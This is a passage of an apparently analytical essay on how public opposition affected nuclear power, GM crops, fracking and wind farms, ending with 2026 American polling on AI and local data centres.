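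The paper drew two critical replies. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, objected that the South Korean figures came from the country's own nuclear utility and that no independent auditor had checked them. They argued that without South Korea, the data showed costs rising almost everywhere from the 1970s. They also said that the French figures left out €10 billion of engineering and other costs, and that small demonstration reactors from the 1950s were a poor guide to modern ones. Gilbert, Sovacool and colleagues, in *Cost Overruns and Financial Risk in the Construction of Nuclear Power Reactors*, pointed out that the paper variously counted 24, 25, 26 and 28 South Korean reactors. They preferred their own sample of 180 reactors in seven countries, more than 97% of which went over budget. Nuclear plants exceeded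 their budgets by 117% on average, compared with 71% for dams, 13% for coal, gas and similar plants, 8% for wind farms and 1% for solar.

In *Apples and oranges* (2017), Lovering, Nordhaus and Yip replied that their critics had confused whether reactors become more expensive over time with whether each one costs more than its builders forecast. This is fair, because an industry can overrun every budget while its costs stay flat. But the critics were right to object that overnight costs exclude interest, which averaged 46% of the upfront cost of an American reactor. Lawsuits, hearings and redesigns do much of their damage through delay, as the earlier comparison between a power station and a data centre showed, so overnight costs leave out a large part of whatever harm opponents did.

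Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*, came closest to separating the causes. They first found that, across 107 American plants, overnight costs more than doubled each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled, although forecasters usually assume that builders get cheaper with practice. Changes of reactor design did not explain the increase, because the first plant was the cheapest in three of the four standard designs they examined.

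They then broke down the cost of one of those designs, a Westinghouse reactor, into 61 items. Indirect costs, such as head-office engineers, site supervisors and temporary buildings, accounted for 72% of the increase between 1976 and 1987. The reactor itself had stayed the same. A government database listed many causes, without measuring how much each contributed, including a rapid succession of new safety rules, design changes made in response, managers preoccupied with inspections, and the resulting low morale among workers.

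Eash-Gates and colleagues studied the rising cost of the containment building, the airtight shell of steel and concrete around a reactor. They attributed about 30% of the increase between 1976 and 2017 to safety inspections and checks that interfered with work on the site, about 30% to research and development, including design changes, and the remaining 40% mostly to worsening performance on the site that no rule had required. In one survey, workers attributed 27% of their unproductive time to missing materials and tools. Regulation still had a visible effect. Workers installed much less steel and concrete per hour in 1980 than in 1979, the year of the Three Mile Island accident.

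The 30% can't be applied to the whole industry. The direct cost of a containment building was only 3–4% of the cost of a plant, and four-fifths of the increase came after 1987, long after Americans stopped ordering reactors. Regulation's full share could be higher, because safety was also one reason for the design changes. Opposition's share is smaller than regulation's, because a partial meltdown would have led to stricter rules even without protesters. The studies support the claim that regulation raised costs substantially, but none measures how much of that regulation was due to public pressure.

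### Similar movements in four countries

Comparing countries is another way to isolate the effect of opposition. France, Sweden, the United States and West Germany all had large anti-nuclear movements in the 1970s and suffered from the oil shocks. Yet France built dozens of reactors, while American utilities stopped ordering them. Kitschelt explained the difference by two characteristics of how each state dealt with its opponents.

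Kitschelt classifies states by how open they are to new demands and how able they are to carry out the policies they choose. A state is more open if it has several parties, an independent legislature and regular ways for outside groups to reach ministers. It is more able to carry out a policy if its central government has control over industry, and less able if that government shares power with regions and independent courts. The table shows each country's classification and the average delay to its nuclear plants by 1984.

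| Country | Open to new demands? | Able to carry out policy? | Average delay (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | Weakly | 86 |
| West Germany | No | Weakly | 56 |
| Sweden | Yes | Strongly | 26 |
| France | No | Strongly | 16 |

Openness affected how people protested. American and Swedish opponents could lobby, petition and work through elections, while the French and West Germans more often occupied sites and fought the police. Capacity seems to have affected delays more than openness did, since the two weaker states had by far the longest delays whether or not they were open. West German opponents who were shut out of national policy could still go to court and exploit divisions between the federal and state governments. French opponents had almost no such options. Even after the Socialists took office in 1981 and allowed local referendums on nuclear projects, regional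 bodies could overrule the results.

Public opposition in Sweden changed nuclear policy but did not quickly end nuclear power. The country's open political system took up the opponents' demands, and after a referendum in 1980 Sweden banned new reactors and required the gradual closure of existing ones. But the state was also capable enough to finish the plants it had already decided to build. According to the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, Sweden's newest reactor went into service in 1985, five years after the ban, and the first two closures under the policy came only in 1999 and 2005.

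Kitschelt's comparison has weaknesses. The delays it counts include any that utilities chose for themselves, and American utilities had a great deal of spare capacity. It also tests an explanation with two variables on only four countries, one for each combination. France differed from the others in more than its politics, since it had a state-owned electricity monopoly and little oil or gas of its own. Kitschelt considered whether a weak domestic energy industry explained the French government's determination, but rejected the idea because Sweden and West Germany also had weak ones and still retreated.

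Kolb's *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements* extended the comparison to 18 rich democracies and found that political institutions mattered, but so did public opinion, divisions among the elite and how ambitious the movement's goal was. Kolb argued that earlier researchers had overrated institutions because they left out opinion and elite conflict and kept studying the same few countries. The goal matters because a government gives up much less by renouncing nuclear power if it has not yet built a reactor than if it has a dozen. Denmark, Ireland and Norway all dropped their plans before building a commercial plant. *The Conflict over Nuclear Energy*, a more recent comparison of Western European countries, also found that neither hostile opinion nor large protests were enough to change policy by themselves.

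### Plants that opponents stopped after they were built

Once a plant is finished, most arguments about cost no longer apply, because the owner has already paid for construction and running a reactor is cheap compared with building one. If the plant still doesn't run, the most likely explanations are political.

Austria is the clearest case of public opposition stopping nuclear power. It completed its first nuclear power station, at Zwentendorf on the Danube, in 1978. Protests had been growing, and the chancellor, Bruno Kreisky, put the plant to a referendum that he expected to win. On 5 November, 50.5% of voters rejected it, a majority of fewer than 30,000 votes. Parliament banned nuclear power the following month, and Zwentendorf never produced any electricity. Kolb concludes that the referendum prevented the plant from opening, which is hard to dispute.

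It is less clear what the voters were rejecting. Kreisky had hinted that he would resign if he lost, and some opposition supporters probably voted against the plant to get rid of him. He stayed, and won the general election six months later with an increased share of the vote. If one voter in a hundred had switched sides, the plant would have opened. Yet Austria has kept the ban through several changes of government.

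The United States has a similar case in the Shoreham plant on Long Island. Suffolk County decided in 1983 that nobody could evacuate the area safely in an accident and refused to take part in emergency planning. The federal government could not make the county cooperate, but its regulators gave the finished plant a full-power licence in April 1989 anyway. By then the plant's owner had agreed to hand it over to New York State for closure. It shut two months later and never restarted.

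Germany took decades to give up nuclear power. In 1975, protesters occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl, near the French border, and the reactor was never built. The movement later helped create the Green party, which joined the national government in 1998. Two years later, that government agreed with the utilities to close their reactors gradually. Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives in 2010, but reversed that decision after the accident at Fukushima in Japan in March 2011. It closed eight of the 17 reactors almost at once and set a deadline of 2022 for the rest. After a short extension during the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the last three shut in April 2023.

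The Fukushima accident determined when Germany decided to phase out nuclear power, but it can't fully explain the decision, since most countries with reactors kept them. *Atomkraft Nein Danke*, a thesis on the decision, describes it as the outcome of four decades of conflict. When the accident happened, Germany had an experienced anti-nuclear movement, an established Green party and a phase-out policy that the government had weakened only months before.

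The economists Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha estimated what the closures cost in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*. They used hourly records from power plants and a machine-learning model to predict how each plant would have run if the reactors closed after 2011 had stayed open. Coal plants and imported electricity replaced most of the lost nuclear power. The paper's 2019 version put the cost to society at about $12 billion a year, most of it from roughly 1,100 additional deaths a year due to air pollution. The 2022 version lowered the total to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year. In both versions, the cost far exceeds the benefit of avoiding nuclear accidents and waste.

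These estimates depend heavily on the value economists place on a life and on what else Germany could have done. Whether voters were entitled to choose a more expensive system is a separate question. But the estimates are evidence that the reactors' economics were not the reason Germany closed them. It closed working plants, at considerable expense, because enough of its citizens no longer wanted them and the parties competing for their votes agreed.

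### Support came back, but construction mostly did not

Americans have since regained much of their support for nuclear power. In Gallup's surveys, the share who favoured it fell from 62% in 2010 to 44% in 2016, then rose to 61% in 2025. The Pew Research Center asks a narrower question, whether people want more nuclear plants. Support for more plants rose from 43% in 2020 to 59% in 2025, with majorities or near-majorities in both parties.

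The peak in 2010 helps test whether a lack of public consent had held the industry back. Permission was also becoming easier to get around then. Congress had offered subsidies, and regulators had replaced two-stage licensing with a single combined licence. The Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2011* records 18 applications for these licences between 2007 and 2009, after almost three decades without a construction permit. If public hostility had been the binding constraint, a wave of building should have followed.

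Only two projects reached major construction, each with two reactors. The owners of VC Summer in South Carolina abandoned theirs in 2017 after spending $9 billion. The Vogtle plant in Georgia had an initial budget of $14 billion, but Eash-Gates and colleagues reported in 2020 that the estimate had reached $25 billion, and it rose further before the second reactor opened in 2024. Natural gas had also become cheap, which the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in the USA* lists as one of the main reasons for the long gap in construction. By about 2010, then, the main obstacle was cost rather than public consent, which may never have been the main one.

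The earlier loss of public consent probably contributed to the high costs. After a generation without building reactors, the United States had few experienced managers, welders or suppliers left, and the companies at Vogtle had to relearn the work. But American costs were already rising steeply in the 1970s, when the industry had plenty of practice.

Reversals elsewhere have also taken decades. Sweden's parliament voted in 2010 to allow replacements for old reactors, 30 years after the referendum. Belgium passed a phase-out law in 2003 and repealed it in 2025. Italy closed its reactors after a referendum in 1987, and when its government tried to return to nuclear power in 2011, voters rejected the idea again, three months after Fukushima. In Germany, opinion turned against the phase-out before it was complete. A poll for the broadcaster ARD in April 2023, the month the last reactors closed,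 found that 59% of Germans thought closing them was wrong and 34% thought it was right. The reactors' owners have been dismantling them.

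## What happened to GM crops, fracking and wind farms?

Rising costs make it hard to say how much opponents contributed to nuclear power's decline. GM crops, fracking and wind farms allow a clearer comparison, because some places refused each of them while others went ahead. Shops and governments across most of Europe turned against GM crops. Ministers abandoned fracking in England after a series of small earthquakes. Wind power has stayed popular, but people who live near proposed wind farms fight them site by site.

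### Europe's refusal of GM crops

Genetically modified (GM) crops carry genes, often from another species, that scientists have inserted in a laboratory. The first to sell widely were soybeans that survive weedkiller and maize that makes its own insecticide. The companies that developed these crops thought regulators were the only obstacle. Bauer and Gaskell write in *Biotechnology* that the companies then met a "second hurdle", public opinion.

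In Britain, the shops acted before the government did. Sainsbury's, a leading supermarket, had sold tomato paste labelled as GM, and Nettleton (1999) recalled that it sold well. Alarming headlines followed in 1999, peaking over ten days in February. The major retailers refused to stock GM products that year, according to *GM Foods* (Birks, 2000), which reported on a London conference about what had gone wrong. Nettleton, who was defending the technology, concluded that campaigners had really wanted a ban rather than labels. The tomato paste also shows how shallow consent can be, since the shoppers who had bought it did not fight to keep it. The paste had at least been cheap, but most of the new crops saved farmers money or trouble and offered shoppers nothing they would notice, so a supermarket lost very little by dropping them.

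The European Union stopped approving new GM crops without ever passing a law against them. In June 1999, Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg said they would block approvals until the EU had stricter rules on labelling and tracing. The five held 30 of the 87 votes in the Council, where member governments decide, and 26 were enough to prevent the necessary majority. The European Commission could legally have approved crops when governments were deadlocked, but it chose not to.

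The moratorium's dates are disputed because nobody formally declared it. The United States counted from October 1998, according to InforMEA, a database of environmental treaties and rulings. The first new approval, for imported sweetcorn, came in May 2004, after the stricter labelling rules took effect.

The United States, Canada and Argentina took the matter to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2003. The EU denied that a moratorium existed, but the panel found that one had been in force from June 1999 until at least August 2003, when the panel began (WTO, 2006). It ruled that the EU had unduly delayed its decisions and that several countries had banned approved products without a proper risk assessment. The ruling was narrower than supporters on either side tended to suggest. *From 800 pages to 1* (2006), a summary of the interim decision, lists questions the panel did not examine, including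 whether GM products are safe and whether the EU may require approval before sale.

The EU could therefore comply by deciding faster, without persuading anyone to grow or eat the crops. According to the WTO (2010), it had authorised 34 GM products between the start of the panel and December 2010, although the United States complained that it had authorised none since August. Nearly all were for import. Guerrero (2025) reports in *Spain*, written for the US Department of Agriculture, that Spanish farmers have grown insect-resistant GM maize since 1998 and that one type, MON810, is still the only GM crop with EU approval for planting.

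Even this maize is grown in few places. USDA's *Biotechnology and other new production technologies in EU* (2015) describes a political agreement that let member states ban cultivation on their own territory for reasons such as land use or farm policy, so they no longer had to argue that an approved crop was dangerous. The maize is banned in all or part of nineteen EU countries, according to a department report that the Genetic Literacy Project's *USDA* (2021) reprinted. The report also mentions farmers' fear that activists will destroy their fields. In 2024, EU farmers planted 70,317 hectares of the maize, all in Spain and Portugal, according to Anses, the French food safety agency. That is about one in every 3,000 hectares of GM crops worldwide.

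### What Europe's refusal did not stop

Farmers elsewhere kept planting more GM crops during the moratorium. The area almost tripled, from 27.8 million hectares in 1998 to 81.0 million in 2004, according to *Biotech Crop Highlights in 2018* (2020). *More than a Food Fight*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reported that by early 2001 more than half of American soybeans and over 70% of American cotton came from GM seed. The total area reached a record 216.0 million hectares in 2025, according to AgriBusiness Global's *AgbioInvestor Updates GM Monitor with 2025 Global GM Crop Data*. The Americas grow most GM crops. In 2024 the United States had 75.4 million hectares, Brazil 67.9 million, Argentina 23.8 million and Canada 11.7 million, according to Plantae's *Global Differences in Regulation of Genetically Modified Crops*.

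Europeans also kept buying GM crops as animal feed. Their livestock eat millions of tonnes of imported soy, and the EU's Joint Research Centre estimated that 14 member countries kept only 8.3% of their soybean imports and 11.3% of their soybean meal separate as non-GM. EU law requires a label on GM food but not on meat, milk or eggs from animals that ate GM feed, so a shopper who would have refused GM tomato paste had no easy way to refuse chicken raised on GM soy. Giving up GM soy would also have raised livestock farmers' feed costs.

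The refusal probably did more to limit which crops became GM than how much land they covered. Soybeans, maize, cotton and canola make up 99.2% of the world's GM area, according to Inf'OGM, a French group that monitors the industry. Most of that harvest becomes feed, fibre, oil or an ingredient that few people recognise. But people eat wheat as bread, and in 2004 Monsanto, then the leading GM seed company, shelved a weedkiller-tolerant variety after export customers in Europe and Japan made clear they did not want it. If regulators had approved it, American farmers could have grown it, but they would have risked losing their buyers.

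### Why Americans and Europeans disagreed

In *Worlds apart*, Gaskell, Bauer and colleagues (1999) compared surveys from 1996 and 1997 with press coverage and policy since 1984 to try to explain why GM food upset so many Europeans but seemed not to trouble Americans. Europeans did at least as well as Americans on basic questions about genetics, so ignorance did not explain the difference. But Europeans more often held alarming beliefs about GM food, such as that eating a modified fruit could alter a person's genes. They had also read more about biotechnology in the press and had less trust in the authorities that regulated it.

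Some of this distrust came from events with no direct link to genetic engineering. The Wilson Quarterly's *Regulating 'Frankenfoods'* summarises the argument of Moore, a policy scholar, that such events had made Europeans lose confidence in science. The obvious example is mad cow disease. British ministers had assured the public for years that beef was safe, then admitted in March 1996 that the disease had probably spread to people and was killing them. The first American GM soybeans arrived in Europe later that year. A more recent study, *Is biotechnology (more) acceptable when it enables a reduction in phytosanitary treatments*, also uses a "trust gap" to explain why acceptance differs between countries.

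A difference in public opinion does not by itself explain a difference in policy, however. *Seeds, food and trade wars*, which examined polls on both sides of the Atlantic, calls it tenuous to treat the WTO dispute as a direct result of public opinion, and suggests that interest groups with a stake in the outcome may have inflamed the dispute. But the surveys came before the moratorium and the supermarkets' withdrawal, so Europeans' attitudes were not merely a reaction to them. Public distrust may have given organised opponents in Europe support that they largely lacked in the United States.

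The share of Europeans reluctant about GM food later fell, from 86% in 1999 to 60% in 2019, according to surveys cited in *Public perception of plant gene technologies worldwide*. European farmers still planted very few GM crops, because the national bans stayed in force and seed companies had little reason to seek approvals for so small a market.

The EU has instead relaxed its rules for some plants made with a newer technology, gene editing, which can change a plant's own DNA without adding genes from an unrelated species. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that the GM laws covered gene editing. The European Commission's *New Genomic Techniques (NGTs)* describes new rules, adopted by the European Parliament and the Council on 17 June 2026, that divide gene-edited plants into two categories. Plants whose changes could also have arisen naturally or through ordinary breeding will count as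 conventional once officials have verified this, although their seed must carry a label. Plants with more complex changes still need a GM risk assessment, authorisation and labelling, as do crops with genes from other species.

Parliament also insisted that plants engineered to tolerate weedkillers or make insecticides be excluded from the lighter category, as Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation* explains. Those two traits made GM crops a commercial success in the Americas. The rules will apply from 17 July 2028, according to the European Commission, ten years after the court's decision.

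### Fracking in England

Fracking companies pump water, sand and chemicals into shale at high pressure to crack the rock and release gas. In April and May 2011, Cuadrilla caused tremors of magnitude 2.3 and 1.5 while fracking England's first modern shale well, near Blackpool in Lancashire. Ministers halted fracking for about a year and a half. They then allowed it on condition that a company stopped whenever it caused a tremor of magnitude 0.5 or more. A magnitude 0.5 tremor is far too weak for people to feel.

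Lancashire's county council refused Cuadrilla's next two sites in 2015, but a minister overruled one of the refusals in 2016. Cuadrilla fracked two more wells there in 2018 and 2019, stopping often because of tremors. On 26 August 2019 it caused one of magnitude 2.9. The limit was 0.5, and each whole step in magnitude means ten times as much ground movement, so the ground moved about 250 times as much as the limit allowed. The government announced a moratorium that November, after the industry's regulator concluded that nobody could reliably predict the size of such tremors.

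Public support for fracking had fallen by then. In the government's tracking survey, 27% supported it and 21% opposed it in December 2013. By March 2019, only 12% supported it and 40% opposed it, with most of the rest neutral. Ministers announced the moratorium six weeks before a general election, and several of the seats their party hoped to win were above shale. They had both a scientific and a political reason to stop fracking, and no public record shows how much each mattered. But the tremors alone did not force the decision. In Oklahoma, the oil industry's disposal of wastewater underground led to a magnitude 5.8 earthquake in 2016, and regulators restricted disposal without closing the industry down.

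Liz Truss's government lifted the fracking moratorium on 22 September 2022, when Russia's invasion of Ukraine had pushed gas prices very high. It promised that fracking would go ahead only with local support, but it had not worked out how to measure that support. Many of its own MPs opposed the change. Truss resigned within a month, and Rishi Sunak restored the moratorium on 26 October.

Nobody fracked a well in those five weeks, but that was too short a time to test whether the moratorium had been holding the industry back. Chris Cornelius, a geologist who had founded Cuadrilla, told the *Guardian* that September that he saw no near-term prospect of fracking in Britain, partly because the country's shale is so broken up by faults. If he was right, geology would soon have limited English shale gas even with permission to frack. Labour won the 2024 election on a promise to ban fracking permanently,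 and its energy secretary, Ed Miliband, said in October 2025 that the government would legislate. A rival party, Reform UK, has promised to bring fracking back.

American gas production roughly doubled between 2005 and 2023, by which time shale supplied most of it. Production grew without nationwide support for fracking. New York State banned it in 2014, while Pennsylvania, which lies over the same gas-bearing rock, became the country's second-largest gas producer. A major difference from England was who got the money. American landowners often own the gas beneath their land and receive a share of its value, whereas in Britain the state owns it, so people living near a well mainly got lorry traffic and tremors. The British industry offered communities £100,000 for each site it fracked and 1% of any revenue, but it never had revenue to share.

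England also kept burning and importing gas, some of it liquefied gas from the United States, where companies had extracted it by fracking.

### Wind farms and power lines

Most Americans say they favour renewable energy in the abstract, as Brookings (2020) notes, but some object to particular turbines because of their noise, their effect on a view or the harm they do to birds. No national movement is trying to abolish wind power, so its opponents rarely appear in histories of famous controversies, and researchers have had to count them.

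*Prevalence and predictors of wind energy opposition in North America* (Stokes, Franzblau and colleagues, 2023) studied wind projects across the United States and Canada between 2000 and 2016. It found significant opposition to 17% of the American projects and 18% of the Canadian ones. The share of projects facing such opposition rose from about one in ten in the early 2000s to almost one in four in 2016, according to Heatmap's *It’s Too Easy to Block a Wind Farm in America*. The typical protest had 23 people.

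UC Santa Barbara, Stokes's university, reported that opposition to wind farms was more likely in whiter communities in the United States and in wealthier ones in Canada. Stokes and colleagues call this "energy privilege", because stopping a wind farm there can leave a poorer or less white community breathing smoke from a fossil-fuel plant for longer. Experts interviewed for Inside Climate News' *Is Race a Major Factor Behind Opposition to Wind Farms?* disagree about how much to conclude from the racial pattern. The correlation doesn't show that race makes people protest, and it may partly reflect other advantages, such as the money to hire a lawyer.

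Wind power grew in the United States and Canada despite opposition. According to ZME Science, wind supplied under 1% of electricity in each country in 2000, but 8% in the United States and 6% in Canada by 2020. Opposition grew along with construction, as one would expect if public opinion is thermostatic and support falls as more gets built, though developers may also have used the best sites first.

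Susskind, Chun and colleagues (2022), in *Sources of opposition to renewable energy projects in the United States*, looked at what went wrong when projects did run into trouble. They studied 53 wind, solar and geothermal projects in 28 states that had been delayed or blocked between 2008 and 2021. Developers permanently cancelled 49% of them, 34% met serious delays and difficulty with permits, and 26% resumed after a stop of months or years (some projects fall into more than one group). The study identified seven sources of opposition:

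- harm to wildlife and the environment
- doubts about a project's finances
- a sense that the public had no fair say
- disregard for the rights of Native American tribes
- fears for health and safety
- disputes between levels of government
- the effect on land and property values

Better technology would help with only some of these. A quieter turbine would not help residents who heard about the project too late, or a county in a dispute with its state. Susskind and colleagues put the potential capacity of the delayed and cancelled projects at almost 4,600 megawatts. In the same years, American companies added more than 100,000 megawatts of wind power alone. The 53 projects are not a complete count, so the true loss was larger, but opponents plainly did not determine how fast the country as a whole built new capacity.

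That may have changed as wind and solar became cheap. Inside Climate News' *Community Opposition and Grid Challenges Slow the Pace of Renewable Efforts* describes a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory survey of people who had helped develop about half of all large American renewable projects from 2016 to 2023. Respondents named community opposition and local ordinances among the main reasons for delays and cancellations. By May 2023, the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law (2023) had counted at least 228 local restrictions on renewable energy in 35 states. Sarah Mills, a researcher at the University of Michigan, told the reporter that cost used to be much of the bottleneck. This is a real version of the earlier invented example, in which consent starts to limit the pace because engineers have loosened another limit.

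Power lines are more vulnerable to local opposition than wind farms, because a line has to cross every community between its two ends. In January 2018, Massachusetts chose a line through New Hampshire to import hydroelectric power from Canada. New Hampshire's regulators rejected the line a week later, so Massachusetts turned to a route through Maine. Construction had begun when 59% of Maine's voters rejected the project in a 2021 referendum. Work stopped for more than a year and a half, until the developer won in court. The line began operating in January 2026, about three years late. Most of its benefits went to electricity customers in Massachusetts, where residents don't see the line.

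### Comparing the three

| | GM crops in Europe | Fracking in England | Wind farms and power lines in North America |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who could say no?** | National governments, supermarkets | Ministers, and councils unless ministers overruled them | Counties, states, courts, sometimes voters |
| **Could it move elsewhere?** | Yes, to the Americas | Companies could drill abroad, but English shale could not move | Wind farms often could, power lines seldom |
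| **Could buyers refuse it?** | Yes in labelled food, hardly in animal feed | No, because gas from all sources mixes | No, for most customers, because electricity mixes |
| **Who gained?** | Farmers and seed companies | The driller and the state, had there been any gas | Landowners, developers and distant customers |
| **What was the result?** | Very little planting, but large imports | Three wells and no commercial gas | Continued growth, with some projects late or cancelled |

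Europe almost completely stopped GM crops within its borders, and England did the same with fracking, but each barely affected how much of the technology the world used. Opponents of wind farms did less damage to any one country's plans, but nothing built elsewhere could replace a power line that New England lacked. Refusal therefore slows a technology most when its product cannot be supplied from elsewhere. People can use an AI model from thousands of miles away, so it is more like soybeans than a transmission line, although the data centre that runs it may depend on such a line.

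Buyers could stop GM tomato paste and GM wheat because they could identify these products and had substitutes that cost about the same. They had much less power over GM animal feed and none over fracked gas. Who gains also matters, but the pattern is less consistent. Fracking had more support in parts of America where landowners shared the proceeds, yet GM soy spread through European farms even though it offered shoppers nothing.

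### The technologies nobody studies

These comparisons all start from famous controversies, and a controversy is more likely to become famous if the opponents win something. Researchers who choose their cases this way leave out technologies that spread even though people resented them, so they will overestimate what opposition can do.

The two studies of renewable energy show how large the error can be. Susskind and colleagues chose projects that had met delay or obstruction, which was sensible for finding out why that happens, but their cancellation rate of 49% overstates the risk to an ordinary project. Stokes and colleagues began with wind projects in general and found that about 17% met significant opposition. Even if half of those had failed because of it, opponents would have stopped only about 8% of all the wind projects.

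GM crops spread in China despite public resentment. *The state of the ‘GMO’ debate* cites a 2016 survey in which 47% of Chinese respondents viewed GM organisms negatively, and nearly 14% thought the technology was a form of bioterrorism aimed at their country. In 2025, China's GM area grew by 79%, faster than that of any other major producer, as farmers planted more GM maize and soybeans. The growth started from a low base, and the government had hesitated for more than a decade before letting farmers grow these crops commercially, perhaps partly because of public hostility. But once the government decided to go ahead, opponents had no independent court or rival party to turn to, and most of the maize was for animal feed.

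## How unpopular is AI, and does dislike stop people using it?

More than half of Americans think AI is bad for society, but about half of American adults use chatbots. Europeans similarly disliked GM crops but went on buying meat from animals that had eaten them. Most polls find that more Americans oppose a local data centre than support one, and during 2026 opinion turned against data centres much faster than it turned against AI.

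### Opinion of AI is negative but steady

In October 2026, 57% of Americans said AI was bad for society and 42% said it was good, according to ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026). Critics also felt more strongly than supporters, as 17% of Americans called AI extremely bad and 2% called it extremely good.

Most Americans want AI to develop more slowly. In a poll of 1,549 adult citizens for *The Economist* on 9–11 May, YouGov (2026) found that 71% thought development was moving too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 2% thought it was too slow. Three weeks later, YouGov found that 65% thought it was too fast, but the two polls aren't directly comparable. Everyone in the first poll seems to have picked a side, while the answers in the second add up to only 88%, so about one person in eight had no opinion. Among those with an opinion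 in the second poll, 74% thought development was too fast.

An earlier Pew Research Center survey gives a similar result when people who were unsure are excluded. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 63% of 5,119 adults thought in February that AI was advancing too quickly and 16% were unsure, which means 75% of those with a view thought it was too fast. Between February and June, roughly three-quarters of Americans with an opinion thought AI was moving too fast, with no clear trend.

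Opinion changed mainly in the year after ChatGPT appeared. The share of Americans who told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023, and was still 50% in 2025. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) also found little change more recently. In early spring, 42% of respondents expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over ten years, compared with 39% in June and July, a difference small enough to be chance.

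### Opposition to data centres rose quickly

Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (2026) reports that 71% of adults opposed "the construction of a data center in your area" to support AI, including 48% who were strongly opposed, while 27% were in favour. Gallup surveyed about 1,000 adults between 2 and 18 March 2026. When it asked almost the same question about a local nuclear power plant, 53% were opposed. Opposition to a nuclear plant has never exceeded 63% since Gallup began asking in 2001 (Gallup, 2026). The nuclear figures don't cover the years just after Three Mile Island, however, and the nuclear question mentioned that the plant would provide electricity, which everybody uses.

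Opposition to local data centres has risen steeply in polls that repeated the question. *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026) reports that in surveys by Change Research, a polling firm, it rose from 26% in March 2025 to 52% that December and 65% in April 2026. Polling by Heatmap, a climate news site, first found 42% opposed. That figure rose to 51% after six months and 71% after nine, according to Gizmodo's *Americans Are Starting to Really Hate Data Centers*, and to 75% by mid-August 2026, according to TechRadar's *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll* (2026).

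Public opinion of data centres' effects also worsened. *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative* (Kennedy, 2026) compares a Pew survey from January with one of 10,548 adults from 20 July to 9 August. The share who thought data centres were mostly bad for the environment rose from 39% to 54%. The share who thought they were mostly bad for home energy costs rose from 38% to 50%, for the quality of life of people nearby from 30% to 49%, and for local jobs, the industry's main selling point, from 15% to 24%.

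The size of the opposition is less certain than its growth. Two polls found much less of it than Gallup did. The polling company Public First conducted one with the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, which reported it in *Data Centers Are Americans’ Least Favored Form of Development* (2026). The other, by Milltown Partners, a public affairs firm that advises leading AI labs, is the basis of *Behind the Backlash* (2026).

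| Poll (2026) | Oppose one locally | Support one locally | Opposed, among those taking a side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, March | 71% | 27% | 72% |
| Change Research, April | 65% | 25–26% | 72% |
| Milltown Partners, May | 34% | 38% | 47% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | 61% | 14% | 81% |
| ITIF, August | 46% | 26% | 64% |

One reason for the spread is that some pollsters let people stay neutral. A quarter of Annenberg's respondents neither supported nor opposed a local data centre, while almost everyone in Gallup's survey chose a side. The last column removes this difference, but the Milltown result still differs from the others. Mentioning AI does not explain the gap, because Change Research asked its question with and without the word and found hardly any difference at the local level. Milltown surveyed registered voters from online panels, with extra respondents in five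 states that have projects under way. Perhaps its description of a data centre was also more attractive.

Milltown is not quite alone, however. The Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* describes a Harvard study that scored support for local projects from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as neutral. Data centres scored 0.51, above petrochemical plants (0.37) and below car factories (0.57) and warehouses (0.61). Saying that opponents clearly outnumber supporters in most polls would be safer than relying on Gallup's 71%.

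Even when the public is divided over a data centre, opponents can be more willing to act than supporters. In Verasight's May survey of 1,000 adults, *What Americans weigh when a data center comes to town* (2026), about 40% said they would sign a petition against a proposed data centre, and fewer than one in ten said they would do anything to support it. People often do less than they tell pollsters they will, but a small fraction of that 40% would be enough to mount opposition at a county hearing. The typical protest against a wind farm involved only 23 people.

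### Bills, water, jobs and the companies

The most common objection to data centres is that they use too many resources. In a follow-up survey in April, Gallup asked opponents to explain their views in their own words, and half gave this reason, with 18% naming water and 18% energy. About one in five mentioned the local quality of life, such as traffic, and a similar share mentioned economic costs, including higher utility bills. Most of the rest objected to AI itself.

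Money was a bigger concern in Milltown's survey. *Tech companies dealing with data center protests locally* (Bove, 2026) reports that 67% of the voters surveyed pointed to rising energy bills, 59% thought the gains from AI would go mainly to companies, and about half worried about the local environment. Respondents could evidently choose several reasons, which makes each one look more common than if people had to think of it unprompted.

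Fear of AI taking jobs is widespread, but people often fear for others' jobs more than their own. In the October poll, 65% of Americans told ABC News and its partners that there was a high risk of AI eliminating many jobs. When YouGov asked in May about jobs that people and their own families depend on, 25% were very worried and another 26% somewhat worried. Among adults under 30, the combined figure was 60%. They are also among the heaviest users of AI, so unfamiliarity does not explain their concern.

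Many Americans also doubt that the government and companies will handle AI well. Gottfried and colleagues found that 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024, and about six in ten were not confident that companies would develop it responsibly. In the ABC poll, a third of respondents saw a high risk of human extinction from AI, compared with 73% who saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems.

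Milltown's best-known result is that only 8% of opponents of data centres *know of* one near their home, according to Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026). Milltown surveyed 6,872 registered voters from 10 to 20 May. Headlines reported that only 8% of opponents live near a data centre, but many others probably have one nearby without realising it, since Bove cites a Pew estimate that 38% of Americans live within five miles of one. Bove also gives 8% as the share of all Americans who know for certain that they have one near them. If so, opponents are no more likely than anyone else to know of one.

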